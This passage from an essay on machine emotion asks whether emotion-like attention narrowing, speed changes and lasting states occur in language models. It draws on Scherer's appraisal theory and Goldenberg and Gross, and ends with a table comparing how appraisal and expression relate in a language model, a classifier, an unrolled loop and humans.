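Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, the dose and the word "thanks". If both score 0, each gets half. If a dangerous dose scores 3 and "thanks" scores 0, the dose gets e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%. The head's attention has narrowed to the threat, although its learned weights haven't changed. Since the shares always add up to one, whatever the dose gains, "thanks" loses, which is a tradeoff in attention rather than energy.

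Whether emotion narrows attention like this in real models has to be measured. Bollepally and colleagues found extra attention to emotion-related words in a small Llama model, mostly in layers 10 to 15. But the user's whole message received only 5.8% of the attention. The rest went to the standing instructions and formatting (44.7%), a marker at the start of the text (34.8%) and the model's own earlier words (14.7%). The study also compared words within emotional messages, with no calm message as a baseline. Fear narrows a person's attention relative to its usual spread, so only a comparison between alarming and dull messages could show the same effect here. Goldenberg and Gross are more certain that there is no narrowing than the evidence allows, but the evidence for narrowing is still thin.

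They are right about speed. A standard pass goes through the same layers for every message, so alarm can't make it finish sooner. Their point that emotion representations work like any other contextual feature is a weaker objection. A question about French grammar would also shift the model's attention, but a crossword narrows a person's attention too, by some of the same means as fear does. Emotion would differ by changing several kinds of processing together in a way that suits the danger.

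Their objection holds only for duration. A shift in attention during a pass ends with that pass, but the father's alarm would outlast its cause, because bodily arousal changes slowly and, as Scherer puts it, emotions "cannot be turned on or off like an electric light". If his daughter said she had been joking, his heart would still pound for a while. As far as Sofroniew and colleagues could tell, Claude has no such lasting state and rereads the text instead.

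Goldenberg and Gross allow for a different kind of persistence. In their example, a group facing a common threat narrows its attention and decides faster, and these changes last through the episode, although no single body contains the group's fear. By the same reasoning, they say, a language model could have emotions if its representations produced sustained changes across several systems. They would look for changes in attention, processing speed, and the type and likelihood of its responses. In a conversation, the accumulating text and successive passes might produce such changes. To test this, a researcher could follow an alarming message with a request for a soup recipe and check whether the model's attention and choices stayed altered for several replies and then recovered.

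Whatever the test showed, a single forward pass would lack lasting change across systems, so it would not be an episode in Scherer's sense. Appraisal could still drive expression within the pass, and the two could have disagreed.

### The three readings applied

The table covers only how appraisal and expression are related, not whether any of these systems has an emotion. The unrolled loop is the six-layer network in which each layer's appraisal depends partly on the previous layer's expression.

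| Reading | Single pass of a language model | Smiley classifier | Unrolled loop | Human episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence: the components change together in response to the same event | Yes, where training has made them agree, if a difference between two messages counts as a change | Yes, because the label and the smiley change together on every message | Yes, because both values rise through the layers in response to the news | Often, but loosely, since faces frequently fail to show what people report |
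| Driven: appraisal causes coordinated changes in components that could vary apart | Probably, because steering shifts the output and instructions can change the tone separately, but no one has shown it for an appraisal and the model's own reply | No, because nothing can change the smiley without changing the label | Not as built, because expression depends on appraisal alone; yes, if it also had an influence of its own | Yes on Scherer's theory, and people can hide or feign expressions, but few studies have measured appraisal |
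| Mutual: the components also change one another through feedback | No for the actual output, which has no route back; untested for an earlier internal stage of expression | No, because nothing in the program depends on the smiley | Yes, if "appraisal" names a function that different units perform in different layers; no, if it names one set of units | Plausible, because hiding emotion loosened the link between feeling and heart rhythm in one study, but the effort of hiding it could explain that |
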